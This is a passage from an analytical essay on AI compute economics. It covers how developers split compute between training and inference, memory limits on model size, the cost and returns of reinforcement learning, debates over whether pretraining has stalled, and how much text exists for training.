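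The $4.50 is also an average, and new capacity would probably earn less. A developer that used too many of its chips to serve customers could fall behind in research and lose those customers to a better model.

### Smaller models for heavy use

A developer that expects heavy use can reduce its inference bill by changing the model itself. Over its lifetime, a model needs roughly

6ND + 2NT

operations, where N is the number of active parameters, D is the number of tokens in pretraining and T is the number of tokens it processes for users. Each training token costs three times as much as a served one, so serving takes more compute than pretraining once T is greater than 3D.

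Take a model with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

- Pretraining: 6 × 1e11 × 2e13 = 1.2e25 FLOP
- Serving 1e15 tokens: 2 × 1e11 × 1e15 = 2e26 FLOP

Serving 1e15 tokens takes almost 17 times as much compute as pretraining the model. That many tokens is not unusual for a popular model. By Epoch AI's figures, Google processes the same number about every ten days across all its products.

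The number of active parameters appears in both terms, but the training tokens appear only in the first. A smaller model trained on more data can therefore match a larger one and cost much less to serve. Sardana and colleagues (2023) worked out this trade-off in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*. They started from a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) had fitted in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, usually called the Chinchilla paper:

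loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. All the models in this table have the same loss according to the formula:

| Active parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining FLOP | Serving FLOP (1e15 tokens) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2e25 | 2.0e26 | 2.1e26 |
| 50 billion | 57 trillion | 1.7e25 | 1.0e26 | 1.2e26 |
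| 33 billion | 156 trillion | 3.1e25 | 6.6e25 | 9.7e25 |
| 25 billion | 420 trillion | 6.4e25 | 5.0e25 | 1.1e26 |

The 33-billion-parameter model needs about the least compute over its lifetime, less than half as much as the 100-billion-parameter model, although pretraining it takes two and a half times as much. Below that size, training on the extra data takes more compute than running a smaller model saves. Heavy use can therefore give a developer reason to train a smaller model with more compute.

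Sardana and colleagues concluded that a developer expecting around a billion requests should train a smaller model for longer than the Chinchilla paper recommends. They trained 47 models to test the idea and found that quality kept improving up to 10,000 training tokens per parameter.

The best model size depends a lot on the constants in the scaling formula. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) refitted the Chinchilla data in *Chinchilla Scaling* and got different constants. With theirs, the replacement for the 100-billion-parameter model that minimizes lifetime compute has about 65 billion active parameters and is trained on 84 trillion tokens, but it saves only 23% of lifetime compute instead of 54%. Either way, the developer would need far more text than the 15.6 trillion tokens Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, and may not be able to find enough.

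Counting operations also understates the chip time that serving takes. Dean assumed that chips reach only about 10% utilization in inference. If training reaches 40%, each inference operation takes four times as much chip time as a training operation. The model in the first row would then use more chip time for serving than for pretraining once it had served 15 trillion tokens, which strengthens the case for a small model.

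### The argument for equal budgets

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* (2024) that developers should spend roughly equal amounts on training and inference. Suppose a developer can cut its inference compute by 1% by spending 1% more on training, with no change in quality. If inference costs ten times as much as training, this trade saves ten times as much money as it adds in training costs. The developer should keep making the trade until the two costs are equal, or make the opposite trade if training costs more.

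The split that minimizes total compute depends on how much extra training compute it takes to reduce inference compute. If cutting inference compute by 1% takes 2% more training compute, total compute is lowest when inference uses twice as much as training. The 33-billion-parameter model in the table has roughly this tradeoff, which is why its inference compute is about twice its pretraining compute.

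OpenAI split its compute almost equally between training and inference in 2025, but only if all R&D counts as training. Final training runs alone used far less compute than inference. Counting all R&D is reasonable because experiments can also reduce the compute needed for inference, for instance by finding a way to make a small model as good as a large one.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about twice as much on compute for R&D and internal use as on compute for serving customers. Growth could explain this split, because a developer pays for a model's research before customers use the model. Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year, or twofold every six months. If research comes about six months before customer use, then spending equal amounts on the two for each model would produce a two-to-one split in any given period. The match with Anthropic's figures could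 easily be a coincidence, since nobody outside the company knows how long the delay is or how much of the R&D figure is employees using Claude.

Slower growth would bring the two budgets closer together. If Anthropic's compute spending grew only 1.4-fold a year, the same six-month delay would give a ratio of about 1.2 to 1. A larger share of the chips would then serve customers, leaving a smaller share for training while the fleet itself grew more slowly.

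### How server memory limits model size

The 2N formula counts only arithmetic. To produce each output token, a chip also has to read the model's parameters and the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for each user's text, from memory. A mixture-of-experts model uses only its active parameters in the arithmetic for each token, but when it serves many users at once, the chip has to read almost all of the parameters because different users' tokens need different ones.

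Kimi K2.6 has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 500 GB. A rack of 72 GB200 chips can read up to 576 TB a second, so reading all the parameters once takes about 0.9 milliseconds. Each read produces one token if the rack serves one user, but 800 tokens if it serves 800 users at once, with a little extra time needed to read each user's cache. Serving a model cheaply therefore requires enough memory for the parameters and the caches of many users.

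The memory figures for the H100, H200 and B200 come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, and those for the racks come from Epoch AI. The last two columns are based on the assumption that parameters take up half the memory and the rest is left for caches.

| Server | Memory | Largest model at 8 bits (total parameters) | Largest model at 4 bits (total parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 0.64 TB | 0.3 trillion | 0.6 trillion |
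| 8 H200s | 1.13 TB | 0.6 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| 8 B200s | 1.44 TB | 0.7 trillion | 1.4 trillion |
| Rack of 72 GB200s | 13.4 TB | 7 trillion | 13 trillion |
| Rack of 72 GB300s | 20.7 TB | 10 trillion | 21 trillion |

A model too large for one server can run on several, but the connections between servers are slower than those inside them, so each token takes longer or costs more. Moving from eight-chip servers to racks raised the practical limit on model size about tenfold, while each chip's memory grew much less.

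The speed at which chips read memory can become a problem before the memory is full. In benchmarks, Epoch AI found that chips reached only about 30% of their peak reading speed and lost another 5 milliseconds per token to other delays. Under those conditions, a GB200 rack serving a 10-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits would need 34 milliseconds per token, even before reading caches. Each user would get at most 29 tokens a second, below the 35 that Epoch AI treats as the minimum for acceptable service.

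Developers can speed up inference with speculative decoding. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, so it reads its parameters less often. Epoch AI finds that this can triple the speed of generating output, but the overall gain is 1.6 to 2 times because reading the user's input is no faster.

Generating tokens faster also raises the cost of each token. Dean considered a hypothetical 2027 inference chip with 17.8 TB of memory, running a 10-trillion-parameter model. One chip could run 440 copies of the model at 45 tokens a second each. Spreading the model over ten chips with only ten copies would raise each copy's speed to 1,350 tokens a second, but each chip would produce only about a fifteenth as many tokens. Dean may have assumed caches that are too large, at 25 GB per copy for 20,000 tokens. Kimi K2.6 compresses its cache and would need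 about 0.65 GB for the same length, though it is a much smaller model.

These limits matter for the largest training runs. Dean expected a run using about 1,000 times GPT-4's training compute to produce a model with roughly 10 trillion active parameters. At Kimi K2.6's ratio of total to active parameters, that model would have more than 300 trillion parameters in total. Storing them at 4 bits each would take about 12 GB200 racks, not counting the memory needed to serve users. To use less memory, a developer could activate a larger fraction of the parameters or train a smaller model on more data.

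A developer could also train a large model and use its output to teach a smaller one, which is called distillation. Dean expected developers to do this, and expected the average model they run for research to shrink from 10 trillion parameters in early 2027 to 2 trillion at the end of that year. A training run can therefore be larger than memory limits seem to allow, but only if the developer is willing to pay for a model that most of its customers will never use directly.

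## How much compute reinforcement learning takes

Before 2024, reinforcement learning (RL) took so little compute that forecasters could leave it out of their estimates. By July 2025, xAI was implying that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. The share of a future training run left for pretraining depends partly on how much further RL can grow and whether its gains justify the compute.

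### The cost of one step

RL training proceeds in steps. In each step, the model makes several attempts at each of a batch of tasks, and a program scores them. The developer then adjusts the model's parameters to make the attempts that beat the average for their task more likely. With N active parameters, generating a token takes about 2N FLOP and learning from it about 6N, so:

compute per step = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × 8N

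Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on maths problems. Each step had 512 problems with 16 attempts at each, and an attempt could run to 16,384 tokens. If the average was 8,000 tokens, one step took:

- 512 × 16 × 8,000 = 66 million tokens
- 66 million × 2 × 14 billion = 1.8e18 FLOP to generate them
- 66 million × 6 × 14 billion = 5.5e18 FLOP to learn from them

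The RL run used 7.3e18 FLOP per step, or 1.5e21 FLOP for the first 200 steps. *Slowdown After 2028* reports that Qwen 3 was pretrained on 36 trillion tokens, so pretraining a model of this size took about 3e24 FLOP. The 200 steps of RL added 0.05% to the pretraining compute.

The actual compute per generated token can be lower or higher than 8N. If all 16 attempts at a problem succeed, or all fail, none is better than the average, so the model has nothing to learn from them. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) drops such problems from the update, so their tokens take only 2N each. However, each token the model reads also takes about 2N, which adds a significant amount of compute for coding agents that work through long files.

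### Why RL needs more chip time than its FLOP suggest

Generating the attempts takes a quarter of the operations but often more than half of the chip time. When a model learns from a finished text, the chips can process all of its tokens at once. When the model writes an attempt, the chips must produce one token at a time and read the model's parameters from memory for each. Attempts also vary in length, so a few very long ones can leave other chips idle at the end of a step.

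Suppose utilization is 10% during generation and 40% during learning:

| Part of the step | Share of FLOP | Utilization | Share of chip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating attempts | 25% | 10% | 57% |
| Learning from them | 75% | 40% | 43% |

Average utilization in RL is 23%, so an RL operation takes, on average, 1.75 times as much chip time as a pretraining operation at 40% utilization. If generation runs at 5% utilization, the ratio rises to 2.75.

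Developers can reduce the waiting. Khatri and colleagues used some GPUs to generate attempts and others to update the model, and compared two ways of coordinating them. In one, the generating GPUs produce a full batch before the updates begin. In the other, called PipelineRL, they run continuously and switch to the new parameters partway through an attempt. Both methods reached similar final scores, but PipelineRL used much less compute to reach them.

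PipelineRL worked best when the updates could run up to eight steps ahead of the generators. That tolerance for delay makes RL easier to spread over several sites than pretraining. A remote site that only generates attempts needs the tasks and regular copies of the parameters, and it sends back mostly text. A model with 1 trillion parameters is 1 TB at 8 bits per parameter. Sending a new copy every ten minutes requires a connection of about 13 gigabits a second, which is modest for a data center. In Epoch AI's hypothetical pretraining run across 23 sites, the sites would have to exchange updates about every five seconds.

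A developer could therefore generate attempts on older chips, or on chips that customers leave idle at night. But using different kinds of chips to generate attempts and to update the model could worsen an existing mismatch. The two jobs already run on different software, which calculates slightly different probabilities for the same token, and RL is very sensitive to such differences. When Khatri and colleagues calculated the model's final layer at 32-bit precision to reduce the mismatch, the estimated ceiling on its score rose from 52% to 61%.

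### RL's share of training compute

OpenAI's o1, the first widely known reasoning model, improved on its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, without using much more training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much RL it used to train o1. The best evidence for that generation of models comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose R1 model had benchmark scores similar to o1's.

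Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that R1's RL took about 6e23 FLOP, or 20% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. The estimate assumes that R1 generated about 2 trillion tokens at 8N FLOP per token, which gives 5.9e23 FLOP for N = 37 billion active parameters. The estimated cost is about $1 million, which Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* compares with the tens of millions that leading developers often spent on pretraining.

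DeepSeek later disclosed a much lower figure for R1-Zero, a version trained with RL alone after pretraining. Khatri and colleagues cite it as 100,000 H800-hours, or 3.75% of pretraining. That many H800-hours would supply at most 3.6e23 BF16 operations. At 15% utilization, the total would be about 5e22, less than a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for R1. R1 went through more stages than R1-Zero, but the extra stages probably don't explain a gap that large.

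o3 came four months after o1, and OpenAI said it took ten times as much training compute. Epoch AI thinks this figure almost certainly refers to RL compute. In *How well does RL scale*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord illustrates the increase by supposing that RL used 1% as much compute as pretraining for o1 and 10% as much for o3.

| Model | RL compute | Compared with pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
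| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | 4e19 FLOP | Under 0.01% | Estimate from disclosed steps and batch size |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | 140,000 H100-hours | Under 1% | Hours disclosed, share estimated |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 100,000 H800-hours | 3.75% | Disclosed |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6e23 FLOP | 20% | Estimate |
| o1 | Unknown | About 1% | Ord's illustration |
| o3 | 10 times o1 | About 10% | Multiple disclosed, share is Ord's illustration |
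| Grok 4 | 10 times Grok 3 | About 100% | xAI's statements, without figures in FLOP |

The first two rows are weak evidence of how much compute frontier developers use for RL. Microsoft and Nvidia first trained their models on reasoning written by o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, so their models benefited partly from other companies' RL.

Grok 4's row depends on a chart from xAI's launch video, in which the bars for pretraining and RL look about equal. If the bars show operations, and Epoch AI's total of 5e26 FLOP is right, Grok 4's RL took about 2.5e26 FLOP. If they show chip-hours, RL would be about 27% of the operations, assuming 40% utilization in pretraining and 15% in RL. In October 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to an equal split but had not quite reached it.

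Developers have disclosed even less about 2026. OpenAI said in August that it was putting its largest planned RL run on hold, but there is no public figure for the size of that run or for the amount of RL in GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI spent half of Astra's chip time on RL at 15% utilization, the reported chips and dates imply that Astra's training compute was 28 to 34 times GPT-4's, rather than 40 to 50 times.

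### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop in compute to better returns from the stages after pretraining. These later stages had been getting about 1% as much compute as pretraining, but with the techniques behind reasoning models, tripling the compute for these later stages was at least as useful as tripling it for pretraining. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these techniques let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute.

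It gives a hypothetical example in which GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train further. If new techniques made the later training more effective, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of later training could produce an equally good model for about a ninth of the total cost.

That explains why a smaller run could be good enough. OpenAI could also have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5 and got a better model still, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time. Each RL experiment takes more compute on a larger model, because the model has to generate the attempts, and OpenAI would also have needed more good tasks. Meanwhile, Anthropic was ahead in coding. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI probably saw GPT-4.5's coding as a disaster, because it thought the model was worse than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

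A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, although Epoch AI isn't sure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one. The saving in compute applies only to the final run. OpenAI's spending on research compute grew so much between 2024 and 2025 that GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

All of this is inferred, because OpenAI has published neither model's training compute. But Epoch AI also predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5, and that seems to have been right, since Astra was reportedly OpenAI's largest run. Transformer calculated that GPT-5 would have needed 1e27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the old pattern of hundredfold jumps between GPT generations. Astra came a year later, and its total training compute is estimated at about 1e27 FLOP or slightly less.

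### Why RL had to stop growing so fast

RL could grow tenfold every few months only because it started so small. Suppose it takes 1% as much compute as pretraining and grows tenfold with each model, while pretraining stays at 100 units:

| Model | RL | Total | Increase in total for the next tenfold step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 101 | 1.09x |
| Second | 10 | 110 | 1.8x |
| Third | 100 | 200 | 5.5x |
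| Fourth | 1,000 | 1,100 | 9.2x |

If RL starts at 1% of pretraining compute and pretraining stays constant, two tenfold increases make RL compute equal to pretraining compute. The first increase raises total training compute by about 9% and the second less than doubles it, but a third would require 5.5 times as much total compute. After that, RL compute can grow only about as fast as total training compute.

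Epoch AI expected RL compute to catch up with pretraining compute by 2026, taking the four months between o1 and o3 as the length of a step. Pretraining compute is also growing, which delays this slightly. If pretraining compute grows fourfold a year and RL compute grows tenfold every four months, RL compute goes from 1% to 100% of pretraining compute in ten months. Grok 4 came out ten months after o1-preview, so xAI's claim is consistent with this estimate, though the 1% figure for o1 is only a guess.

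Splitting a fixed number of operations equally between pretraining and RL halves the compute for pretraining. If compute grows 4x a year, that sets pretraining back by six months. The delay is about nine months at 2.5x a year and two years at 1.4x, the rate Nesov expects once spending levels off. If chip time is fixed instead of operations, and RL uses 1.75 times as much chip time per operation as pretraining, an equal split of operations leaves pretraining with 36% of the chip time. The delay at 4x a year is then almost nine months.

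A developer could go beyond an equal split between pretraining and RL by giving RL 90% of a run's operations. It could also move chips to RL from experiments, which use far more compute than final runs do. Either change would give a one-time boost, letting RL compute grow faster than the developer's chip fleet for a while.

Developers may run short of suitable RL tasks before they run short of chips. Each task needs a reliable way to score attempts, and Epoch AI doubts that developers can easily find or write enough varied tasks. It also notes that RL research could carry a lasting overhead if developers have to run many experiments to find out which tasks and rewards work.

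### Whether RL creates abilities or brings them out

If RL can teach a model things that pretraining didn't, a developer might want to give it most of the compute. But if it mainly makes a model better at using what it already knows, adding RL compute will eventually stop helping unless pretraining compute grows too.

Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. They compared models before and after RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which scores each attempt with a program or against a known answer. For maths, they tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They ran similar tests on code and on problems with images.

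The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate training experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% as RL continued, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

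Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the original model could solve. In GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 24 of the 25 problems had at least one solution with sound reasoning. The same pattern appeared in code, where a model is very unlikely to pass a full set of software tests by chance.

But pass@k can be high when k is large, even if a model rarely solves the problems. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If RL raises that 1% to 50% on most problems and lowers it to zero on a few, pass@256 can fall even though the model has become much more useful.

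In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov draws a more worrying conclusion from the same data, that the original model's score where the two curves cross might be an upper bound on what even much more RL could achieve. The curves cross somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the benchmark. The crossing point barely changes with different RL methods, and it shifts to fewer attempts with more training. Nesov also cites an experiment in which training on just 1,000 written examples of reasoning brought a model close to the performance of RL-trained ones, which suggests that the model already had much of the ability.

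He treats this as a possibility rather than a finding, and the experiments are too small to establish a limit. Yue and colleagues' own RL runs used a 7-billion-parameter model and at most 1,024 attempts per step, at 8,192 tokens each. Even 450 such steps would take about 2e20 FLOP, roughly a millionth of what Grok 4's RL may have taken. Yue and colleagues leave open whether scaling up RL would change the result. Sampling 32 attempts per problem in training instead of 8 helped slightly, but the original model still did better at high k.

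Longer training has given some different results. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, a project that trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks. ProRL's developers reported that the trained model found solution strategies beyond those of the original model.

Cheng and colleagues found both effects in their 2026 experiments. After RL on maths, Qwen3-14B solved fewer problems from AIME 2024, a US school maths competition, in 1,024 attempts per problem than before. On BoxNet, a planning task that it rarely solved at first, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. The effect also depended on the training data, since adding code to the maths problems reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024 on one coding benchmark.

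They also compared the methods the model used on 240 questions, with 16 attempts at each before RL and 16 after. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the attempts after RL used a method that had not appeared in the 16 attempts at the same question before RL. On one coding problem, all the attempts before RL compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 after RL used a much more efficient binary search.

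This doesn't prove that the model gained a new ability, because the original model might have tried binary search on its hundredth attempt. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that RL can increase pass@k just by making rare methods more common. But a method that appears once in a thousand attempts is close to useless to a user, so making it appear in most attempts gives the model a new ability in practice. The practical limit is that RL can't reward a method the model never tries. Larger pretrained models probably succeed at least occasionally on more kinds of tasks, which is a reason to keep increasing pretraining along with RL.

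### How scores rise with RL compute

Khatri and colleagues measured the returns to RL more systematically, in a study that used over 400,000 hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. They fitted an S-shaped curve to a model's score on held-out maths problems:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, and C is the compute spent on RL. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

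They used the curve to compare methods in short runs and combined the best into a recipe called ScaleRL. Then they trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the rest of the run. Three repeats of a smaller run gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other.

B was about 2 for ScaleRL. At that value, if a model makes half of its possible gain with a given amount of RL compute, it makes 90% with three times that amount and 99% with ten times. Further RL on the same model and tasks then adds almost nothing, so developers have to raise the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues found several ways to do this, including longer attempts and larger batches. The clearest improvement came from using a larger model. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, passed the smaller model's performance with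 a sixth of the RL compute.

The ScaleRL run was large for published research but very small for a leading developer. At 15% utilization, its 100,000 GB200-hours would have supplied about 1.4e23 FLOP, roughly 1/2,000 of what Grok 4's RL may have taken. The curve tracks performance on new problems of the same kind as the training problems, so it doesn't show how much RL on maths helps with other work.

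Cheng and colleagues tested that in 2026 by comparing the S-curve with a straight line, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the score. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of training, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Both fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. After that, the model trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on maths and code leveled off like the S-curve. Predictions were good for maths and less reliable for coding and planning. Cheng and colleagues also cite Meta's report that training scores for its 2026 model Muse Spark rose along a straight line as RL steps increased.

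Even a straight line on these charts means that each equal gain takes ten times as much compute as the last. Doubling the compute is too small an increase to show which of the two curves will hold over the next hundredfold increase.

### Ord's case that RL scales poorly

Ord's *How well does RL scale* begins with two charts OpenAI published for o1. In one, 100 times as much inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%. In the other, 100 times as much RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL slope was half as steep, so at that rate going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. OpenAI's chart for o3 agrees fairly well, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% with 10,000 times as much RL compute.

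From this, Ord calculates how much RL would match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next:

1. Each GPT generation used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before.
2. Earlier studies suggest that 100 times as much training is worth about 1,000 times as much inference.
3. RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, so matching 1,000 times the inference takes 1,000,000 times the RL.

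By his estimate, developers have already increased RL compute a millionfold, which at most doubled the cost of training because RL started from almost nothing. A second millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million. That would mean replacing each GPU in the data center that trained Grok 4 with five data centers of the same size.

He also argues that most of RL's benefit comes from teaching models to use longer reasoning. In one comparison, the RL-trained model used about 30 times as many tokens as the original. RL training is a one-time expense, but the developer or its customers pay for the extra tokens on every request.

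The charts are good evidence that RL had lower returns than inference on one maths competition. The millionfold figure is much less certain, because it combines several rules of thumb, and an error in any of them changes the exponent. If RL needed 1.5 times as many factors of ten as inference, rather than twice as many, the figure would be about 30,000. If 100 times as much training were worth only 100 times as much inference, it would be 10,000.

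Ord thinks the poor returns fit a basic weakness of RL. In pretraining a model learns something from every token, but in RL it may generate thousands of tokens and be scored only on whether the final answer was right. He estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining. One commenter replied that a constant disadvantage would only shift RL's curve to the right, not flatten it. The curve would flatten only if RL became less efficient as training went on, which could happen if, for example, developers moved to longer tasks that still gave only one score at the end.

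Another commenter objected that inference can't replace RL, because without RL a model's score stops improving at some point however long it thinks. Ord agreed that RL makes longer reasoning useful, but said this supports his claim that users will have to pay for that reasoning. The commenter expected them to pay, because a model that can do longer tasks is worth more. Ord doubted that most consumers, who now pay about $1 a day, would pay more than about $10, but said businesses might pay much more for work such as coding.

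AI companies' revenue has grown a lot since that exchange, which supports the commenter's view. But the growth could come from more customers and requests as well as from higher spending per task, so it doesn't show how much more reasoning per task people will pay for.

### Whether pretraining has stalled

Ord's pessimism about compute also rests on his view that pretraining had already stalled. When a critic cited Nesov's analysis against him, Ord replied that he and Nesov disagreed less than it seemed. He accepts that the scaling laws may still hold, meaning that more compute still improves a model's predictions of text at the expected rate. But he thinks that pretraining compute has grown by less than 3x a year since GPT-4, down from more than 10x, and that each tenfold increase now brings less practical benefit.

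His main evidence is GPT-4.5. OpenAI trained it with about ten times GPT-4's compute, was disappointed with the result and soon withdrew it. Almost three years after GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model had used only about twice as much compute as GPT-4.

Nesov argues that GPT-4.5 should have been a modest improvement, because the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much compute, and the systems for another jump of that size won't exist until 2028 to 2030. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* supports this. It uses eight Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute, and finds that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the trend predicts.

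A comment under *How to update if pre-training is dead* suggests comparing GPT-4.5 with DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 rather than with the original GPT-4. This would better isolate the effect of scale because the models' methods are closer in age. R1 and Kimi K2 each took about 3e24 FLOP of pretraining, 100 to 200 times less than the comment's estimate for GPT-4.5, or perhaps 70 to 140 times less after allowing for their more efficient designs. The comparison is still imperfect because GPT-4.5 never got the RL that made R1 strong.

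Astra's reported size weakens the claim of a stall but fits Ord's growth rate. An increase to about 45 times GPT-4's compute in three and a half years is almost exactly 3x a year, and pretraining compute alone must have grown more slowly if RL took a large share. Ord's other claim, that each tenfold increase in compute now improves models less, is harder to test because Astra combined more compute with two years of improvements in methods. Ord suggests the gains may have shrunk because developers had already trained on the best writing, such as books, and were adding lower-quality text.

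## Whether there is enough text to train on

Ord's explanation concerns the quality of the text developers have left, but they may also have too little of it. Larger pretraining runs need more tokens, and compute is growing much faster than the amount of text people write.

### How many tokens a run needs

A developer with more compute can train a larger model, use more text, or do both. Doing only one wastes compute, because a small model eventually learns little from extra text and a large model needs a lot of text to make use of its size. For a given budget, some ratio of tokens to active parameters therefore gives the best model. If C is training compute, N is active parameters, D is tokens and r is that ratio, then:

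- C = 6 × N × D
- N = D ÷ r, so C = 6 × D² ÷ r
- D = √(C × r ÷ 6)

If r stays the same, 100 times as much compute requires 10 times as much text. If compute grows by a factor of 3.55 a year, the text needed grows by a factor of about 1.9 a year.

Estimates of r, the best number of training tokens per parameter, have risen over time. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, the Chinchilla paper found a ratio of about 20 at 6e23 FLOP, while Meta found about 40 for Llama 3 at 4e25 FLOP. Nesov thinks the ratio may keep rising because the average quality of text falls as datasets grow.

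Mixture-of-experts models seem to need even more text. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained models in which up to 98% of the experts (the blocks of parameters that a token can be sent to) were inactive for any given token. With compute held fixed, sparser models performed better, and the best ones had fewer active parameters and more training tokens. Nesov infers from one of their charts that the best number of training tokens per active parameter is about 3 times as high for a model using 1 in 8 of its experts as for a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, and about 6 times as high for a model using 1 in 32. Multiplying Llama 3's 40 tokens per parameter by these factors gives 120 and 240.

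The table applies the formula to 4e27 FLOP, which the 2026 system at Abilene could supply, and 5e28 FLOP, which Nesov projected for 2028. The last column shows the largest run that could be trained on 200 trillion tokens, or five passes over a 40-trillion-token dataset.

| Tokens per active parameter | Basis | Tokens for 4e27 FLOP | Tokens for 5e28 FLOP | Largest run with 200 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
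| 20 | Chinchilla | 115 trillion | 410 trillion | 600 times GPT-4 |
| 40 | Llama 3 | 160 trillion | 580 trillion | 300 times GPT-4 |
| 120 | 1 in 8 experts active | 280 trillion | 1,000 trillion | 100 times GPT-4 |
| 240 | 1 in 32 experts active | 400 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 50 times GPT-4 |

In the first row, text doesn't become scarce until a training run is 600 times the size of GPT-4's. In the last row, it becomes scarce at about the estimated size of GPT-6 Astra's whole training run. The choice of r therefore matters as much as the size of the dataset.

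### How reliable the ratio for sparse models is

Abnar and colleagues used at most 1e21 FLOP per run, so applying their result to 4e27 FLOP means extrapolating by a factor of four million. Other studies also find that sparse models train best on more tokens per active parameter than dense models do, but they differ on how this gap changes as compute grows.

Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, fitted a formula to more than 280 models. Its recommendations imply that the gap shrinks quickly:

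| Training compute | Tokens per parameter, dense | Tokens per active parameter, 1 in 32 experts active | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e20 FLOP | 5.7 | 37 | 6.5 |
| 1e21 FLOP | 5.1 | 20 | 4.0 |
| 1e22 FLOP | 4.7 | 11 | 2.4 |

If that trend continued, sparse models would soon need no more text than dense ones. But Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, found the opposite trend in models that use about 8% of their experts. Their formulas imply that the ratio rises from about 2.4 at 1e20 FLOP to about 7.5 at 4e27 FLOP. Abnar and colleagues also found that as sparsity increases, the best number of active parameters falls faster at larger compute budgets.

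Even so, Tian and colleagues' formula gives lower totals than Nesov's calculation, about 180 trillion tokens for a 4e27 FLOP run and 620 trillion for a 5e28 FLOP run. Their dense models need much less text than Llama 3 did, which more than offsets the larger gap. Their fit comes from runs of at most 3e20 FLOP, so these totals are also very rough. A range of 180 to 400 trillion tokens for a 4e27 FLOP run seems reasonable, with 400 trillion as a high estimate rather than a central one.

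Developers might also make their models less sparse than the scaling laws recommend. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) found that when they counted only operations, predicted performance kept improving as the share of inactive parameters rose to 98.5%, the highest they considered. But very sparse models use chips less efficiently, and for a cluster of four servers running for five days, they predicted that a less sparse model would do better. Still, the 1-in-32 case is plausible, because Kimi K2.6 already leaves about 97% of its parameters inactive.

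### How much text exists

The largest datasets that developers have disclosed are 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, both released in 2025. These figures don't show how much more text the companies could have used. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, had about 240 trillion tokens before 2023, but that includes spam, duplicates and other text that developers normally filter out.

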